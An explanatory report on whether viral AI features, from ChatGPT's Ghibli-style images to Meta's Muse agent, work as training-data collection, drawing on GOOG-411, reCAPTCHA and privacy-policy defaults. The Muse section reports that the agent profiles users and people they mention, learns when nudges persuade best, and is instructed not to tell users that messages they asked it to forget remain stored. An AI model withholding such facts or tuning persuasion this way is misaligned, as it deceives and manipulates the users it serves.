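# Viral consumer features as a source of training data for frontier AI labs

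## What is being claimed when a viral feature is called a data collection strategy?

A viral feature is a consumer feature whose use surges suddenly as people share it for its novelty. Frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, have had several: image generators, video apps and personal agents that quickly drew very large numbers of users. These companies also train their models partly on what users type and upload, so people sometimes conclude that the features are, or at least work as, a strategy for collecting data.

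Suppose a user uploads a family photograph to OpenAI's ChatGPT and asks for a version in the style of an animated film. The first picture gets the grandmother's face wrong, so the user asks for another, likes it, and sends it to relatives. Many people did something like this in the spring of 2025, and *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (University of Sydney, 2025) reports that demand crashed the system.

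OpenAI could now hold a good deal. In OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, in the version of May 2026, the company lists what it collects:

- the prompt and the uploaded photograph
- the features the user tried and the actions the user took
- any feedback the user submitted on a response
- the time of the visit, the type of device and the general area it connected from

OpenAI also says on its help pages that, depending on the user's settings, it may use prompts, the model's responses, images and files to improve its models. The record could therefore contain both pictures, the rejected one before the accepted one. Sharing is less certain to be recorded. Creating a link inside ChatGPT leaves a trace on OpenAI's servers, but saving the picture and posting it through another app may not. Interaction data is everything of this kind that users leave behind, including prompts, uploads, edits, ratings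 and behaviour after a reply.

### How user data can enter a model

Training a model like the one behind ChatGPT starts with pre-training, a first large pass over text and images. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. Each attempt slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences. OpenAI names three sources of material for its models but does not say how much each contributes: the public internet, outside partners, and a group made up of users, paid human trainers and researchers.

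Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, what tone it takes, and which of two possible pictures it tends to produce. Much of this work relies on people picking the better of two outputs for the same request. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving every output a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so they are equally likely to prefer either output if the scores are equal, and they prefer A about 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. The developer then adjusts the main model towards outputs that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

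Comparisons of this sort, like a thumbs-up, are explicit feedback, meaning judgements that someone deliberately gives. The user with the photograph gave only implicit feedback by asking for a second picture, because the lab has to infer the judgement from behaviour. According to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the established methods need curated datasets with explicit feedback on each output, while conversations containing implicit feedback are abundant.

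A viral feature can produce plenty of feedback, but its meaning can be unclear. A user who asks for another image may think the face was wrong, or may just want to see what else comes out. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests users' follow-up messages as a training signal, drawing on two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Using the content of the feedback, for instance that a user wanted clarification, improved a model's answers to short, human-written test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

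One common explanation of why users matter to a lab is the data flywheel, in which users supply data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. The idea is older than chatbots. When Google released voice search for phones, MIT Technology Review (2008) quoted Jim Glass, a speech researcher at MIT, predicting that Google would collect the speech of everyone who used it and "improve their recognizer even more."

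The other is the compute flywheel, in which use brings in revenue and investment, these pay for the computing power to build better models, and better models attract more use. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, explains the company's growth this way in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. In this account, computing power supports research, research leads to products, and revenue from those products pays for more computing power. User data is not part of the loop. If Friar is right, a viral feature could help OpenAI build a better model even if no family photographs were used to train it.

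### Intent, function and effect

The phrase "data collection strategy" conflates three claims that need different evidence. The claim about *intent* is that the lab launched the feature at least partly to get data. The claim about *function* is that the feature supplies data that the lab uses. The claim about *effect* is that this data improves the model or the lab's position.

Intent depends on what decision-makers had in mind. Planning documents would support a claim of intent, as would statements by the people who approved the launch, especially early statements, or a design choice with no plausible purpose other than collecting data. Records showing that the lab wanted subscribers and thought about the logs only later would count against it, as would a decision from the outset to exclude the feature's data from training. Intent also comes in degrees, since data may be the main reason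 for a launch, one of several, or a welcome by-product that nobody planned around.

Evidence that a viral feature functions as a source of training data comes from the training pipeline. Privacy policies are weaker evidence than people tend to assume, because a statement that a company *may* use content establishes only permission. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that six large US developers appear to train on users' chats by default, which makes use likely in general. OpenAI goes further in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, stating that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. This is a direct claim that conversations as a whole are used for training, but it doesn't establish whether the pictures from one particular month were used. A technical report describing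 the training set would settle the question, as would proof that the lab had deleted the data or filtered it out.

The cleanest test of whether a feature's data improved a model is to train two models that differ only in whether they had that data and compare them on the same tasks. Improvement after a surge in use is weak evidence, since the lab will also have bought chips, hired researchers and changed its methods in the meantime. The comparison should also account for data the lab could realistically have obtained another way. If it could have paid a few thousand people for equally good judgements, the surge saved it some money, which is a much smaller effect than giving it something rivals cannot get.

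Each claim can be true when the others are false. A lab may launch a feature to gather data and then find the data useless. It may launch one only for revenue, then train on the logs a year later because they are available. It may train on millions of restyled photographs without improving its model. And a feature can greatly improve a lab's position through the compute flywheel even if its data contributes nothing.

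The most ambitious version of the claim, that viral features keep a lab ahead through the data they bring, needs every link in a chain:

1. The feature causes a surge in use.
2. The lab retains data from the surge, and the law and users' settings permit training on it.
3. The data holds a usable signal: information the lab can separate from noise and does not already have.
4. Training on that signal produces a better model.
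5. The better model attracts more users, who supply more data.

The full claim fails if any one of its five links fails. Users may opt out, their requests may be so alike that the millionth adds nothing to the first ten thousand, or the model may improve in ways that users never notice. Even if each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. More modest claims can survive a failed link. If only the last one fails, the lab has still gained one improvement from the surge, but not a self-reinforcing loop.

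### GOOG-411

Consumer services were gathering training data well before chatbots existed. GOOG-411, an unusually well-documented example, was a free telephone directory service that Google launched in the United States in April 2007. A caller named a city and then a business or type of business. Speech recognition software turned the words into a Google Maps query, and a synthetic voice read out the results. No human operator was available if a call failed.

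In May 2007, Google said publicly that it wanted GOOG-411 to reach people who had no internet connection and were not adept at text messaging (Google, 2007). That October, Google vice president Marissa Mayer gave a different reason in an interview quoted by Search Engine Land's *GOOG-411 Winds Down, Bing-411 Parties On*. She doubted that the service would ever be profitable and said Google had really built it because "we need to build a great speech-to-text model". The company's speech experts had asked for speech from many people saying many different things, so that later systems could, for example, transcribe video for search.

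Others at Google ranked the priorities differently. Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) draws mainly on Mike Cohen, who built the company's speech group. His main reason for the service was to offer local search by phone, though the article adds that the logged calls were also "a source of valuable training data". In *Deploying Goog411* (2008), Beaufays, one of the engineers, listed access to all the data among the advantages of hosting the service, along with the freedom to change any part of it. Mayer spoke within months of the launch and Cohen more than three years later, which slightly favours Mayer's version, but Cohen was closer to the work. Together, the accounts support the claim that data was a recognised benefit and, according to Mayer, a planned purpose, but they don't settle whether it was the main one.

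GOOG-411 clearly functioned as a way to collect training data. *Deploying GOOG-411* (Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues) describes a pipeline in which Google saved and transcribed the calls, retrained the system's main components on them, and put those components back into the live service. Google tested on the newest calls and trained on all the older ones.

The measured gains from the calls were more mixed than the service's reputation suggests. The measure was the share of requests that the system correctly recognised and accepted, with false acceptances held at 10%. For the acoustic model, which maps sound to speech units, 64 times as much training data raised that share by 8 percentage points, or about 1.3 points per doubling. For the language model, which predicts the words callers are likely to say, training on typed queries from Google Maps beat training on the recorded speech by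 6 points. Combining the typed queries with speech and business listings added 5 points over the typed queries alone, so the calls improved that component by at most 5 points beyond what Google could achieve with data it already had. Correct acceptances rose by roughly 25 points over seven months, though the test sets changed during that time.

The larger benefit came in another product, Voice Search, which Google released in November 2008. Cohen told Xconomy that its initial models, based on GOOG-411 data, "performed very well". Google's *Goodbye to an old friend* (2010), which announced the closure of GOOG-411, also credited the service with helping to lay a foundation for the company's later speech products.

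The value of the surge in use that follows a launch depends on what the lab wants to learn from it. In the engineers' paper, Bacchiani and colleagues tracked the share of calls that ended with the caller connected to a business or receiving its details by text message. Google treated a completed call as implicit feedback that the software had understood. The share peaked in the quiet weeks before the official launch, when advertising had stopped and most callers were experienced users. At the launch, traffic jumped and the share fell sharply, because newcomers were trying out the system and did not care to finish their calls. A curious caller's hang-up looks much like a hang-up after a mistake, so the spike brought more calls but made each one less informative. This mattered less for the acoustic model, which could still use the recorded speech.

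GOOG-411 was hardly viral. Search Engine Land cites surveys in which 66% to 77% of respondents had never heard of, or never used, particular free directory services. GOOG-411's engineers credited a "steady growing stream of data".

### reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test on a web page that asks visitors to type distorted letters to prove they are human. In 2007 a group at Carnegie Mellon University led by the computer scientist Luis von Ahn released a version called reCAPTCHA. The university announced at the launch that visitors' typing would help convert printed text into computer-readable letters for the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. Von Ahn also said openly in Scientific American's *If You Use the Web, You May Have Already Been Enlisted* that people were transcribing old books and newspapers while they proved they were human.

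*reCAPTCHA*, published by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues in September 2008, sets out the method. Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. When they disagreed on a word, or produced one that wasn't in the dictionary, the system showed the word to web users beside a control word whose correct reading was already known. A user who typed the control word correctly passed as human, and the system recorded their reading of the unknown word as a plausible guess. Each human guess counted as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote. A reading needed 2.5 votes to be accepted, so two people who agreed with each other and with one program were enough. About 68% of the words needed only two human answers.

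The group then checked the output against professional transcriptions of 50 old *New York Times* articles. reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of 24,080 words right, compared with 83.5% for standard text recognition. In its first year it deciphered more than 440 million words. Google bought the company in 2009, and *Teaching computers to read* (von Ahn and Cathcart, 2009) announced that Google would use the technology to fight spam and improve its scanning of books and newspapers.

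The effect was easy to show with reCAPTCHA because the users' answers were themselves the product, so nobody had to train a model and see whether it improved. The control word also let the system check every contributor. A restyled family photograph allows no such check because there is no known right answer to test the user against.

Intent can be proved in both cases because people responsible for the project stated its purpose under their own names, close to the launch. reCAPTCHA's design is further proof. The system could not check the unknown word, so asking for it did nothing to establish that the visitor was human and made sense only as transcription. GOOG-411's design offers no such proof. A speech team would save calls and retrain on them whether the data was the goal or a by-product, so without Mayer's interview the case for intent would be largely circumstantial. Similarly, if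 a frontier lab releases an image generator under a privacy policy that permits training and is plainly delighted by the surge, that doesn't show it launched the feature for its data, because one would expect both either way.

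## Which features went viral, and were they launched to gather data?

### The image surges of 2025

OpenAI released a new image generator inside ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Users could upload a photograph and ask for a new version by naming a style. The style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company co-founded by Hayao Miyazaki, caught on. The University of Sydney traces the trend to OpenAI. Software engineers in Silicon Valley took it up next, then governments. The White House made a Ghibli-style picture of a crying woman facing deportation.

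Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that 130 million people used the feature in the first week and made more than 700 million images (Business Standard, *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*). That is over five images each on average, so many people must have asked for another version or tried a second photograph. On 31 March, chief executive Sam Altman posted that ChatGPT had added a million users in the past hour, and that the original ChatGPT had taken five days to reach its first million (Engadget, *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today*, 2025).

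Both figures describe a usage spike, a rapid rise in users or requests after a launch, part of which usually fades. The 130 million include people who already used ChatGPT, and the million sign-ups cover a single hour. Neither figure measures retention, the share of that week's new users who still used ChatGPT months later. Interest in making images did last. Free Press Journal reports that Indian users made more than a billion pictures in under a month with a later version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, but they may not be the people who first came for a Ghibli portrait.

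Google released an image editor called Nano Banana in its Gemini app, a rival to ChatGPT, on 26 August 2025. Users could upload several photographs, combine them, and refine the result over several messages. Google suggested redecorating a room or putting a tutu on a chihuahua, but one of the biggest crazes did not come from its suggestions. In Business Insider's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of Gemini, said that an influencer in Thailand had made a 3D figurine of themselves and that the idea then spread to Vietnam and Indonesia.

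By 4 September, Woodward had reported 200 million edited images and 10 million new Gemini app users, according to 9to5Google (2025). *Here’s why usage of Gemini’s Nano Banana image editor is growing* reports that his figures two weeks after the launch were 500 million images and 23 million new users. Raisinghani (2025), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reported a total of more than 5 billion images on 13 October. If these counts are comparable, users made about 22 million images a day in the first nine days and well over 100 million a day between mid-September and mid-October. Image totals don't show whether the same people kept using the feature, because newcomers may have replaced those who left.

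Woodward addressed retention more directly when he told Business Insider that "a lot" of the new users had gone on to use Gemini for other tasks, but he didn't give a rate. The app had 650 million monthly users by then, 200 million more than in July. That total includes people who came for other reasons, and it can rise even if most of those who came for one craze stop using the app.

Each of these users left a record much like the one in the family photograph example. Google collects broadly the same kinds of data as OpenAI. According to PolitiFact, this includes prompts and any photo or video that a user puts into Gemini. Because Nano Banana encouraged people to edit in several steps, its records probably contain long chains of corrections.

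### The allegation about faces

On 29 March 2025, four days after OpenAI's release, Luiza Jarovsky, co-founder of the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy, wrote on X that the Ghibli trend was also "OpenAI's PR trick to get access to thousands of new personal images". ETV Bharat's *Why You Should Think Twice Before Uploading to Ghibli AI Generators* repeated the claim and added that clear, high-resolution faces would be ideal for improving facial recognition and deepfakes.

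Business Today's *PR trick to gain access to thousands of images* (2025) raises the objection that OpenAI could take faces from the public web, but Jarovsky argued that uploaded photographs have advantages over scraped ones. CryptoRank's *The dangers of ‘Ghiblifying’ your selfie with ChatGPT* reports her view that people who upload a picture voluntarily are consenting under Article 6(1)(a) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which would leave OpenAI freer to use it than a scraped one. The Tatva also summarises her argument that only OpenAI receives the original photograph, while social networks and rival AI companies see the cartoon. She also thought the trend would get people used to uploading their photographs to ChatGPT.

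The point about exclusivity holds for photographs that people have never posted anywhere, including many family photographs. The legal point is weaker because the article she cites requires consent to specific purposes, and someone who wants a cartoon has not obviously agreed to help train a model. Other people in the photograph have not obviously agreed either, and may not know it was uploaded.

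Jarovsky based the claim that OpenAI trains on such pictures on the company's policy, which lets it use what people submit unless they opt out. The policy is good evidence that OpenAI had permission to train on them. But calling the trend a trick is a claim about motive, and the policy can't explain why OpenAI released one particular feature, because it covered all of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had made no formal statement on the privacy worries at the time, according to CryptoRank, but insisted that privacy and security were among its top priorities. More generally, OpenAI states on its consumer privacy pages that it does "not actively seek out personal information" to train its models, and that it wants them to learn about the world rather than about private individuals. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, it adds that it works to remove personal identifiers from training sets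 wherever possible.

This only partly answers the allegation. A company can avoid seeking out personal information and still train on what users share unprompted, and OpenAI tells users that the content they share makes its models more accurate. Removing identifiers works well for names and telephone numbers but is harder with a portrait, where the face is the identifier. OpenAI's statement, if true, counts against a plan to collect faces, but it doesn't rule out that some were used in training.

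### What a restyled selfie could teach a model

Even if OpenAI did train on the selfies, each one would probably have changed its image model very little. The model could already draw faces convincingly, or the trend would never have started. OpenAI (2025) describes its training material as mainly public data and data from partnerships, and the public web already has many portraits.

Some photographs would be worth more than that because they show things a model may have seen too seldom, such as people who rarely appear in published pictures, bad lighting, cluttered kitchens, or the same person at several ages. Lightcap named India as ChatGPT's fastest-growing market, so the uploads may have filled gaps in a collection that leaned towards other countries. However, a lab could also fill these gaps by paying for photographs, which would come with clearer permission.

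The restyled picture is even less useful on its own, because it came from the model. Training on it without any selection mostly teaches the model to do what it already does. To learn editing, a model benefits from examples with a source photograph, an instruction, and a result that follows the instruction while keeping the person recognisable. Users supply enormous numbers of photographs and instructions but almost never a correct result, because hardly anyone already has a good Ghibli-style version of their photograph.

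The parts of the record that say something about the result are therefore likely to be worth more than the face:

- **The prompt** tells the lab what people want, which helps it decide what to test and improve. During a craze, millions of prompts are nearly identical.
- **A correction**, such as "her face is too round", identifies a fault and the direction of the remedy. The lab still has to check whether the next picture fixed it.
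- **A choice between two images** made for the same request can go almost directly into the training of a reward model.

Even a choice between two images carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the reward model already predicts, correctly, that people will pick image A 88% of the time, the average choice carries about 0.53 bits. At 99%, it carries about 0.08 bits. The lab learns most when people are about equally likely to pick either image, and it may see few new comparisons like that when everyone is asking for the same kind of cartoon.

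Real choices are also messier, because a user who asks for a second version often changes the request too, so the two pictures are no longer responses to the same request. The lab could solve this by showing two images side by side, but then it would have to generate twice as many, which is unattractive when it can't keep up with demand.

This ranking fits an older page for business customers, where OpenAI says it uses data from ChatGPT users in the second stage of training. Judgements about outputs are especially useful in that stage. Collecting faces would have been an odd way to get training value from the Ghibli trend if that had been OpenAI's main reason for wanting it.

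### Why OpenAI and Google launched the image features

Altman called the response "biblical demand", and Fortune (2025) describes him as stunned by it. His surprise is weak evidence that nobody planned the data collection, though people sometimes treat it as proof. A million sign-ups in an hour would surprise a company whether it released an image generator to gather data or to sell subscriptions.

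The limits on free use are slightly better evidence of OpenAI's motives. When OpenAI announced the rollout, it planned to give the generator to everyone, paying or not. It then delayed free access because of the demand, and it reported problems with new sign-ups for more than a day. A lab that mostly wanted photographs would have had some reason to let in as many people as possible and limit each to an image or two, because the first upload already contains the face.

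OpenAI soon did something like that. By the time The Decoder published *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*, free users had limited access, and Altman was warning that a shortage of capacity could delay other products. But a company short of chips would also ration access if it never looked at the photographs. The delay in giving free users access suggests that when OpenAI had to choose, it put paying customers ahead of free users and any data they would have provided, but it doesn't show that OpenAI gave no thought to data.

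The best evidence for Jarovsky's view is that OpenAI helped start the trend. This supports the "PR" half of her phrase, since sharing playful pictures made with a new product is advertising, which brings in users whether or not the company wants their photographs. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reports that OpenAI also restricted part of the trend's appeal by adding a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, a rule it had already described for an earlier generator in 2023. That looks like caution about artists' objections and has little bearing on whether OpenAI wanted the data.

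Google's executives talked about reach. Woodward stressed new users, strong growth among people aged 18 to 34, and a larger share of women. Raisinghani said Google added Nano Banana to Google Search and to NotebookLM, a research and note-taking tool, to put image editing where people already were. These statements fit a commercial motive well, but executives have good reason to talk about users and creativity even if they also value the data, because saying they want people's photographs would be poor advertising. The Thai figurine craze seems less likely to have been planned, because an influencer's idea set it off, although Google built the editor and could hope that something would catch on.

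Both companies seem to have launched these features mainly to win users, with data as a benefit they could expect. Google and OpenAI had each run consumer services long enough to know that logs are useful, so it would be surprising if nobody involved had thought of it, but that falls well short of a covert plan. Later training on the pictures would not change this assessment much, because it would show how the companies used the pictures, not why they launched the features.

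### Muse and Dots

The same question applies to the personal agents of 2026, which handle much more revealing data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Meta launched one called Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. People can message it in its own app or through WhatsApp. With permission, it reads and sends email, books travel, fills in forms and buys things. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

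By 6 October, Muse had 4 million users and more than 5 million downloads, and had reached first place in Apple's US App Store, according to Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). Muse may not have gone viral in the way the Ghibli portraits did. Meta advertised it on billboards and offered it inside an app that people already had, so its rise may owe more to promotion than to sharing. Four weeks is also too short to tell how many people who set it up out of curiosity will keep it.

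OpenAI announced its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents that work by themselves, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* gives scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems as examples of their tasks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works across whichever apps its user connects.

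A connected agent can see a user's whole inbox, including messages from people who never agreed to this, while an image generator receives only what the user chooses to upload. Time read Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in the agent's files, and found that Muse builds profiles of its users and of people they mention. The profiles cover how people met, what they have in common and what they quarrel about. Muse updates them every hour and analyses the day's conversations each night. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

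Meta gives each user a virtual machine, a dedicated computer in its cloud, and stores these profiles there. Their immediate purpose is to help the assistant serve that user, so their existence doesn't show that Meta trains on them. Two other arrangements are more relevant to whether it does.

The instructions direct Muse agents to share "lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. A lesson might be about when nudges are most persuasive. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings and told Time that the company uses this de-identified information to improve the product overall, and does not pass it directly from one user's machine to another's. Meta could do this without changing a model's weights, for example by rewriting the instructions that every agent receives.

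Meta may also train its models on people's interactions with Muse. Its launch announcement tells users they can opt out, which implies that training is on by default. Meta also says it doesn't share conversations or the data on a user's machine with its advertising systems. Neither the announcement nor Time's article makes clear whether opting out of training also stops the lessons. Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the message in which they mentioned it may remain, and the agent's instructions tell it not to point this out.

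OpenAI promises ChatGPT users control over whether it uses their chats to improve its models. But an agent such as a dot also opens websites, fills in forms and drafts emails, and users can't tell from a promise about chats alone what happens to the data from that activity.

This record could be much better training material than portraits. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it keeps a full log of what it has done. When a user approves a draft, rejects it or rewrites a sentence first, the lab could get a clear judgement on a specific action. Software can also check the results of many tasks, such as whether a booking went through, which it can't do for a restyled photograph. These checks are limited, because a purchase can go through even if the agent chose the wrong shoes. Even so, a lab might learn more from a few million people using an agent every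 day than from a far larger number who each make one figurine.

Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, writes in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that many people have questioned whether Muse is another of Meta's ploys to gather as much personal data as possible. Meta's history makes the suspicion understandable. But an assistant that manages someone's email has to read it, so one would expect Muse to have broad access whether or not Meta launched it to gather data.

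Meta's stated aims are commercial and, in the case of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more ambitious. The company offers paid subscriptions to people who want more than the free version. A month before the launch, Zuckerberg wrote that everyone would have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Such an agent needs personal data, but that doesn't show that training other models on the data was a reason for the launch.

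The shared lessons are stronger evidence of intent than anything on record about the two image features. They show that Meta had written learning from users into the agent's instructions within a month of the launch, rather than realizing much later that old logs might be useful. But the lessons also make Muse a better assistant, whereas reCAPTCHA's unknown word did not improve the service for the person typing it. Meta plainly meant to learn from Muse's users. It is much harder to say whether Meta would have launched Muse without that benefit, though the subscriptions and Zuckerberg's enthusiasm suggest that it would have.

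Meta has also promised to release a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta could not read the contents. If Meta wanted Muse mainly for its data, it would have little reason to build this, unless it expected few people to turn it on.

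## Who decides whether a user's chats are used for training?

Most AI labs let users choose whether their chats are used for training, but the lab sets the default. Under an opt-out default, the lab trains on a user's data unless the user turns the setting off. Few people seem to do so, so the default matters more than the existence of a choice.

### What the companies' policies allow

King and colleagues found that six large US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) appear to train on chats by default. They studied 28 documents published by the companies, most dating from May 2025 or earlier. They started with each company's main privacy policy, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find anything else a new user would see. OpenAI's rules alone spanned six documents. The researchers labelled passages on topics such as collection, storage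 and sharing, using categories taken mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's labels.

The researchers sometimes had to interpret what a company's policies left out. Amazon's written policies, for example, didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, which told users that Amazon might keep their interactions and use them to improve its AI models.

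The same problem affects the finding on children. Four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but only Google said it would, for users aged 13 to 18 who opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and didn't mention treating minors differently, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on their chats. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18. Anthropic didn't accept minors, although it didn't require proof of age.

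The paper is inconsistent about uploaded pictures, which matter most for the image surges of 2025. Its text lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies that may train on users' images, but its summary table has "No" for Google and "Not Specified" for the other two. OpenAI's help pages list images and files among the material it may use, which resolves the question for OpenAI. Microsoft said it removed metadata and blurred faces before training on images, which would remove most of what worried critics of the Ghibli trend.

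The table below shows the settings for consumers. Except for the Claude row, it describes policies as of May 2025, and companies often revise them.

| Chatbot | Training by default | Way out | Storage of chats | Exempt from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic), from September 2025 | Yes | Privacy setting | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Team, Enterprise and developer-platform customers |
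| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Account setting or temporary chats | Indefinite for at least some chats; 30 days for temporary ones | Organisations, unless they opt in |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, for adults | Temporary chats; other routes unclear | 18 months, adjustable to 3 or 36; three years for chats that staff have reviewed | Users aged 13 to 18, unless they opt in |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Opt-out offered | Limited, with exceptions | Signed-in users under 18 |
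| Meta AI | Yes | None clearly described | No stated limit | None stated |
| Nova (Amazon) | Yes, according to a notice in the chatbot | None stated | Indefinite | None stated |

All six companies appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Some settings have changed since. Meta's agent Muse came with an opt-out in September 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes a July 2026 revision that added details about longer tasks and connected apps, again only for consumer accounts.

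Users who want to find out from a provider's privacy policy whether their chats are used for training have a lot to read. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares 74 past and present versions of policies from 11 AI providers in five countries. The average version was 3,346 words long, about 54% longer than the 2019 average for ordinary software. By a standard readability formula, the median 2025 policy required almost 16 years of schooling to understand. About three-quarters of the sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes".

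Tao and colleagues also compared the timing of the policy changes with industry events. Companies often rewrote their policies as they launched products. When the French company Mistral released its products in December 2023, for example, it replaced a statement that it "does not collect private or customer data" with a description of what it collected. Changes also followed regulators' actions, but after a longer delay. The researchers present these as correlations. They suggest that a company's lawyers think about data before a launch.

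### Anthropic and GitHub change their defaults

Until 2025, Anthropic was the exception among the six because it trained on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they opted in. At the end of August that year, it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out (Wheeler, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, 2025). According to *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), users had to make a choice by 28 September to continue using Claude.

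Existing users saw a pop-up about updated terms, with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a switch for training that was already on. Everyone had to respond, but anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training, even if they hadn't noticed it. Anthropic would have learned much more about what users wanted if it had made them choose "yes" or "no" with neither selected in advance.

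*Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* reports that a user's permission to train covers new chats and coding sessions, and any old ones the user resumes. Anthropic keeps this material for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It says it filters or obscures sensitive data, doesn't sell users' data, and leaves deleted conversations out of future training. Tao and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy allowed it to train on conversations its safety team had flagged, regardless of the user's choice.

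The longer storage period may be as valuable to Anthropic as the new default. A lab that keeps chats for only 30 days has to decide quickly how to use them. With five years, it can return to old conversations when it develops a better training method, or when a new product makes requests it had overlooked relevant. But a hacker or a court order could also expose users' chats for much longer.

Anthropic said that the data would help it build more capable and useful models and strengthen its safeguards against scams and abuse. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that the company pointed to its announcement when asked what had prompted the change. Anthropic clearly valued the chats, since it gave up a privacy advantage over its rivals to get them. This is better evidence that a lab wants data than the launch of a popular image generator, because the change did nothing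 for the product besides supplying data.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, made a similar change in 2026. Its assistant, GitHub Copilot, suggests code as people work. Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026) reports that GitHub had previously said it didn't train on data from any Copilot plan. On 25 March GitHub announced that it would start training on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans on 24 April, unless users opted out.

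The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* lists prompts, outputs, code snippets, filenames, project structure and feedback among the data covered. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft but not with outside providers of AI models. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says the company won't train on the contents of private projects "at rest", meaning code in storage. GitHub may still train on a snippet that passes through Copilot while someone works on a private project. If a programmer uses Copilot all day, these snippets could include a good part of the project's code.

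GitHub rightly kept people opted out if they had already told it not to collect this data for product improvement. Its chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, explained the change by saying that in internal tests, training on data from Microsoft employees had led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. That supports the claim that usage data helps, and it also shows that GitHub could measure a benefit before it trained on any customer's data.

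### Business customers

Both companies exempted their business plans, and King and colleagues found that this is typical. A business customer's prompts can contain trade secrets or its clients' data, and a customer buying thousands of licences can refuse to sign until the contract rules out training. Samsung restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT after a leak of sensitive code. An individual subscriber lacks that bargaining power and can only change the setting or leave.

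The default depends on whether the customer is an organisation or an individual. People who pay for Claude Pro or Max, or for Copilot Pro, have the same default as free users, although King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default. Mistral instead divided its users by payment, training on chats from its free service but not from its paid one.

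The exemption makes the training sample less representative of professional work. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use Copilot on university code only through university-managed licences. Anyone who wants to use a personal plan must first turn training off and get written approval. Many large employers have similar reasons to keep their code out of training. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that students and teachers who get Copilot Pro free are also exempt. Much of the remaining sample therefore probably comes from hobbyists, freelancers and people at firms with looser rules, and GitHub will see relatively little of the large, old, private software that many professionals maintain.

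The gap is smaller for general chatbots, since people also use their personal accounts for work, and it hardly matters for a viral image generator, because the people making cartoons of their families are consumers anyway.

### How many people change the setting

People often keep the default setting because changing it takes effort, and they put off small tasks that bring no immediate reward. Many never learn that the setting exists. Others take the default as a recommendation, and the wording can encourage this. OpenAI labelled its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make people feel guilty about turning it off.

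Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, asked 211 UK adults who used chatbots at least monthly what they did about privacy. Only 61 (29%) knew that they could opt out of training, and 15 (7%) had done so. At least three-quarters of those who knew about the option had therefore not opted out.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* that most of the ChatGPT users they interviewed didn't know about the opt-out, which at the time involved a form that OpenAI linked from an FAQ page. A switch in the settings menu is easier to find, but Malki and colleagues' results suggest that it didn't make opting out common.

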